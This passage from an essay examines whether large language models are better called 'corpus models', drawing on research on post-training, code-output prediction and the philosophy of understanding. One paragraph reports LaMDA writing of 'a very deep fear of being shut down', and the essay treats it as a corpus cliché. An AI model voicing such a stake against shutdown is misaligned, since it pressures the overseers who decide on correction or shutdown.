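Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a corpus. Veres writes that the data "is their only resource for learning", but Ladyman and Nefdt answer that this is no longer true, because models are also trained on human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Veres could call these judgements data too, but they don't form a corpus, because they are opinions about texts, usually ones the model has just written, rather than a collection of texts.

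Training on ratings can change a model's bias without changing its corpus. Suppose that raters dislike answers that assume a nurse is a woman, and that training on their ratings lowers the model's probability for "she" from 0.8 to 0.5. If the ratings had instead raised it to 0.9, the name "corpus model" would lead anyone investigating the bias to look in the training texts rather than the ratings.

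Ladyman and Nefdt also mention retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. This objection is weaker, because retrieval changes what the system can answer but not the model's adjustable numbers, and it mostly adds more text.

A stronger objection comes from training on automatically checked answers, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant form of post-training for reasoning models. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains, the model writes several attempts at a problem, for example in mathematics or programming. A program checks which are correct, and an algorithm then makes the correct ones more likely. The problems may come from an existing collection, but the model writes the solutions it learns from. The reward depends on whether a solution is correct,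 not on how often people have written it, so a correct solution that nobody has written before earns the same reward as one from a textbook.

How far this takes a model from its corpus is a matter of dispute. Researchers often measure it by the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If it has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that training on checked answers often raised this figure for small k, while for large k the trained models often did worse than the pretrained models they came from. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that one can read this as "sharpening", in which the training makes the model more reliable at what it could already do, while the underlying knowledge still comes from pretraining. If later training did nothing else,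 Veres could say that the corpus supplies the contents and later training only rearranges them.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why the overall figure can be misleading. The researchers trained a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters. Late in training, its success rate on single attempts at two sets of hard problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. But the model now solved some problems that the pretrained model had failed in all 256 attempts, although it failed a larger number that the pretrained model had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had not yet answered correctly, its success rate over 256 attempts on difficult tests exceeded the pretrained model's.

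Failing 256 times doesn't prove that an ability is absent. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. So the pretrained model may already have been able to produce some of the new solutions, but with very low probability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the training can create new abilities, because a model that practises simple steps can combine them into lines of reasoning that the pretrained model lacked.

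*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) partly supports both sides. In the models studied, internal representations changed very little during training on checked answers, and a simple linear correction to the pretrained network often reproduced the trained network's behaviour well. Most of the improvement came on problems the models already handled fairly well. Training on hard problems most expanded the range of problems they could solve, but long training on them made the models forget easier ones.

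On this evidence, much of what a reasoning model contains still comes from its corpus, and "corpus model" remains a fair description of where the model started. It poorly describes the goal of the later training, which rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble the corpus. "Language model" also fits less well after such training, because the model's probabilities no longer estimate how a text written by people would continue, which is what Jelinek's group at IBM wanted from a language model.

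## What the name implies about understanding, and the rival names

Veres writes in his paper's conclusion that neural networks have become "universal mimics", able to imitate processes that clearly follow rules, and he describes what they do as "parroting". He took that word from Emily Bender and colleagues, who had called language models "stochastic parrots". Elsewhere he grants that models know a good deal about how code is put together, such as which brackets must match, but he calls their knowledge of what code means "either absent or very limited".

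A program's meaning is unusually easy to test, because it is what the program does when a computer runs it. Someone who understands a short program can work out its output on paper.

### The 2021 experiment

Jacob Austin and colleagues set a model this task in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). The model had 137 billion parameters and could not run code. Each simple Python problem came with a correct program, an English description and three examples of inputs with their outputs. The researchers varied which of these the model saw, then asked what the program would output for new inputs. In the easier version, the model had to get one output right, and saw two examples if the prompt included any. In the harder version, it had to get two outputs right, and saw at most one example.

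| What the model saw | One output right | Two outputs right |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 16.4% | 8.6% |
| Description only | 17.6% | 8.4% |
| Examples only | 27.2% | 10.2% |
| Program and examples | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Description and examples | 28.6% | 12.8% |
| All three | 24.6% | 9.8% |

A program determines every output, so anyone who could follow code would do better with the program than with one or two examples, which leave many possibilities open. The model did better with examples, and Austin and colleagues concluded that models are "in some sense not really 'reading' the source code".

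Veres reports the figures correctly, but his conclusion that the model was not considering the meaning of the code "at all" is a little too strong. Adding the program to the examples raised both scores slightly, although adding it to the description and examples lowered them. The program-only scores support Veres better. That prompt was the same in both versions, and 8.6 divided by 16.4 is about 0.52, so when the model got one output right, it had only about an even chance of getting a second one right for the same program. A person who had worked out what the program did would be far more consistent.

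Veres also cites a test of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. OpenAI's researchers chained simple steps, such as converting text to lower case and removing the vowels, and found that success fell exponentially as the chain grew. Veres thinks human programmers would be unlikely to show this pattern. But if each step succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, whoever writes it. With p = 0.99, ten steps succeed 90% of the time, and with p = 0.7 only 3% of the time. The exponential decline is therefore not evidence that Codex lacked understanding. Codex differed from a careful programmer in its value of p, which better training can raise.

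### Predicting programs since then

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, set a much harder version of the task. They gave models only a program and its input, with no tools, for 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to difficult contest problems. They asked for the final output of a short run and a longer one, and for the values of certain variables inside a loop and just after it. One program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates several running counts. It goes through the loop five times in the short run and 1,002 times in the long run, which ends with the number 251502.

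OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason at length before answering, got 93.0% of the short runs and 77.0% of the long ones right. It scored 65.5% on values inside the loop and 63.5% on values after it. With reasoning set to the minimum, its score on short runs fell to 46.2%. The prompts contained no example outputs to imitate, so the model had to get its answers from the code. Some programs were too hard for every model. On a long routine for optimising flows through a network, the best setting answered 6 of 120 questions correctly. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

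Training aimed at the task helps too. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, a 2025 paper, trained models on step-by-step records of running programs and tested them on some of Austin's problems. Chen, Bucur and colleagues describe a similar experiment at Meta, in which such records raised a model's score on an output-prediction test from 44.6% to 73.9%. The model's success rate at fixing real software barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%, so tracing a program and repairing one are evidently different skills.

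METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the second kind of skill by a "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, though the second estimate could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's staff published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Finishing tasks that long requires code that does the right thing as well as being well formed, but the results don't show that models can trace code unaided,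 because they usually run and correct it as they work.

"Absent or very limited" therefore no longer describes what the best models know about the meaning of code, though their knowledge is still uneven. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models and found that scores varied significantly between programs that do the same thing in different ways. The models also sometimes gave the right output but got the intermediate steps wrong.

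The result most favourable to Veres comes from *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026). The researchers gave open-source coding models a formal statement of a programming language's rules and asked whether a program would run or which rule it would break. In some tests they altered the language, for instance by swapping keywords. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the researchers concluded that the models still relied heavily on patterns from pretraining. When the stated rules conflicted with the corpus, the models often followed the corpus. The experiment did not include the strongest closed models, so it doesn't show whether they have the same weakness.

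Elsewhere, the models' limits now lie in work that a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

None of this progress affects Veres's indirect proof, which rests on the models' success and never used the remark about weak semantics.

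The word "mimics" is harder to defend because, at least for calculation, a good enough imitation is the real thing. A system that imitates an adding machine and gets new sums right is adding, whereas a recording of a violin is not a violinist.

### What a system has to learn to fit a corpus

The name "corpus model" identifies what engineers fitted a system to, but leaves open what the system had to learn in order to fit it. A system that models a corpus does not necessarily only repeat it, so the easy inference from the name to "this understands nothing" fails at its first step. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 of the million possible additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, with their answers. A table of the corpus can answer 1% of the possible questions, while a system that has learned to add and carry digits can answer all of them. Both reproduce the corpus perfectly, and both are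 corpus models in Veres's sense because both came from it.

Jiří Milička, a quantitative linguist at Charles University in Prague, agrees with Veres about what large language models are models of, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about what they contain. In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), he calls them models "not of language but of text". He considers describing a model as a huge corpus compressed into a much smaller database, which users search by writing prompts and which fills the gaps between its entries. He calls this description "precise but incomplete" because it doesn't explain how searching a database could help someone write a new paper on a new topic.

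Milička prefers to think of the model as a simulator. To predict the next word of a letter perfectly, a system would have to simulate whatever determined that word, including the events in the letter, the writer's mind and the intended reader. He writes that current models are far from this ideal but already simulate many of the processes behind texts.

The argument is sound for an ideal predictor, but whether an actual model simulates anything has to be tested. Programs are good for testing this because the process behind their output is known exactly. A model that gives the right values halfway through a long loop has reproduced at least part of that process. Gao and colleagues' results show that a model can also reach the right answer without doing so. Researchers can't compare a model's steps with those of a person writing a letter, and different trains of thought can lead to the same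 words.

Milička also distinguishes the model from the characters it simulates, such as the helpful assistant that users meet. On his view, "large language models cannot do this" means only that researchers failed to find a character that can. The gap between 46.2% and 93.0% for one model makes this caution reasonable, and Austin's model may also have been able to do more than its prompts brought out. But if the rule is applied strictly, no one could ever show that a model lacks an ability.

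### Patterns of use without a user

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023), offer a different account of why models write so well. They start from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that, in a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Texts record only part of that use, because people also use words while pointing, working and living together, and most of that never reaches a corpus. A system that captures the patterns in texts therefore captures part of their meaning, contrary to Bender and Koller, who argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

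Durt and colleagues nevertheless deny that models understand or feel anything. They think the patterns in human writing explain the output well enough. When they gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, it wrote of feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts, as a real participant might. A Google engineer came to believe that Google's LaMDA was sentient when it wrote of "a very deep fear of being shut down". Durt and colleagues point out that computers afraid of being shut down are an old cliché, as in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They compare a language to a glove shaped by the many hands that have worn it, and a model's output to the glove moving with no hand inside.

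This argument is convincing about testimony. A model trained on a corpus full of frightened people would produce such sentences whether or not it felt fear, so they are very weak evidence that it does. The argument is less convincing about the program that ends in 251502, because Chen, Bucur and colleagues chose the input themselves and no common phrase leads to that number. It also removes one reason for believing that models understand, but it doesn't show that they don't.

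Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Durt and colleagues allow that, "in a pragmatic sense", models often seem to know which facts are relevant. The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends distinguishing competence at tasks from agency, which would involve things like beliefs and desires. Test scores are direct evidence about competence, but whether a model is also an agent or a subject is a separate question, which the name "corpus model" doesn't help answer. Learning a language from what others say doesn't rule out understanding, since people learn their languages that way too.

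### Comparing the names

Ladyman and Nefdt say much the same about the whole proposal. They write that "the philosophical questions remain the same" under either name, but admit that "language model" might invite more assumptions. This gives Veres a practical case, since a name can mislead people without changing the facts. It also raises the question of what assumptions the alternatives would invite.

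According to Milička, language models got their name because engineers wanted to model language at a time when systems could barely produce a grammatical sentence. They used texts as their source of information about language, but texts also reflect facts about the world. Chomsky objected to corpus linguistics that "New York" occurs more often than "Dayton, Ohio" without being any more grammatical. Corpus linguists answer by comparing such frequencies with facts about the world, and in this case the difference roughly matches the difference in population. Language models make no such correction, so they learn facts about cities together with facts about English. Veres could cite this to support his claim about what the models contain.

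Milička mentions two other names in passing. He uses "large textual models" when rewording the title of one of his own papers more exactly. He also suggests that if the name should reflect researchers' aims, it should now be "cognitive models", because they want to model human thinking. Veres's original complaint would apply even more strongly to this second name, because psychologists already use "cognitive model" for a theory of how the mind works, and a system can solve human problems without solving them as humans do.

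The writer Ted Chiang compares a model to a "blurry JPEG" of the web, an image file that saves space by discarding detail. The comparison fits the sizes involved. If each of Llama 2's 70 billion adjustable numbers takes two bytes, the model occupies 140 gigabytes. Its 2 trillion training tokens, at about four letters each, come to roughly 8,000 gigabytes, or 57 times as much, so the model can't contain most of that text word for word. But the image can mislead people, because a compressed copy can also contain rules that reproduce the original exactly, as when a million sums are stored in the shortest way, as the rule for adding.

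| Name | What it conveys | What it obscures |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The original aim, and the ability to handle new sentences | The facts, opinions and habits mixed in with the language |
| Corpus model | The source of the training, and why different collections give different biases | What the model can do beyond its corpus, and its later training |
| Textual model | That the evidence is writing, without tying the model to one collection | Who chose the texts, and its later training |
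| Cognitive model | What researchers now want the systems to do | How little a good result reveals about human thinking |
| Blurry JPEG | That the model loses detail and fills gaps plausibly | Procedures that give correct answers to new questions |

Of these, "textual model" makes Veres's main correction with the fewest drawbacks. Unlike "corpus model", it does not suggest that the goal is to reproduce one set of documents, which was Grindrod's main objection. But it loses the reminder that somebody selected the documents, which Veres wanted for discussions of bias. That reminder is of limited help, because a model can develop new biases by recombining unbiased elements, as Durt and colleagues point out.

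Lin's article suggests another risk. "Stochastic parrots" and "blurry JPEG" were first used in arguments with a limited scope, but people repeated the phrases without the arguments and came to treat them as general theories of what models are. The same could easily happen to "corpus model". Lin cites research showing that users already confuse generating text with searching for it, and a name that mentions a stored collection might well encourage that confusion.

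### Who uses the term

So far "corpus model" has been used too little to mislead many people. Philosophers discuss the name, but Ladyman and Nefdt still call the systems large language models, as do the engineers who test them on code. Lin, writing in 2026 about how words distort people's ideas of these systems, uses "large language model" throughout. Bolhuis and colleagues use the term too, despite their complaint about it. Borchmann, who answers the comparison of these systems to parrots by calling for "a new science of ornithology", defends the standard name outright.

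Milička calls the established term misleading but keeps it "for historical reasons", because it would be difficult to change. Milička (2025) still uses it when describing new English and Czech corpora made up entirely of model-generated text. Such corpora make Veres's term slightly ambiguous, since "corpus model" could now also mean a model that produces a corpus.

Veres does not seem to have campaigned for the name. The 2022 paper is the only work on the University of Bergen's list of his publications with "corpus models" in its title. The list ends with a 2023 article written with Jennifer Sampson, "Self supervised learning and the poverty of the stimulus".
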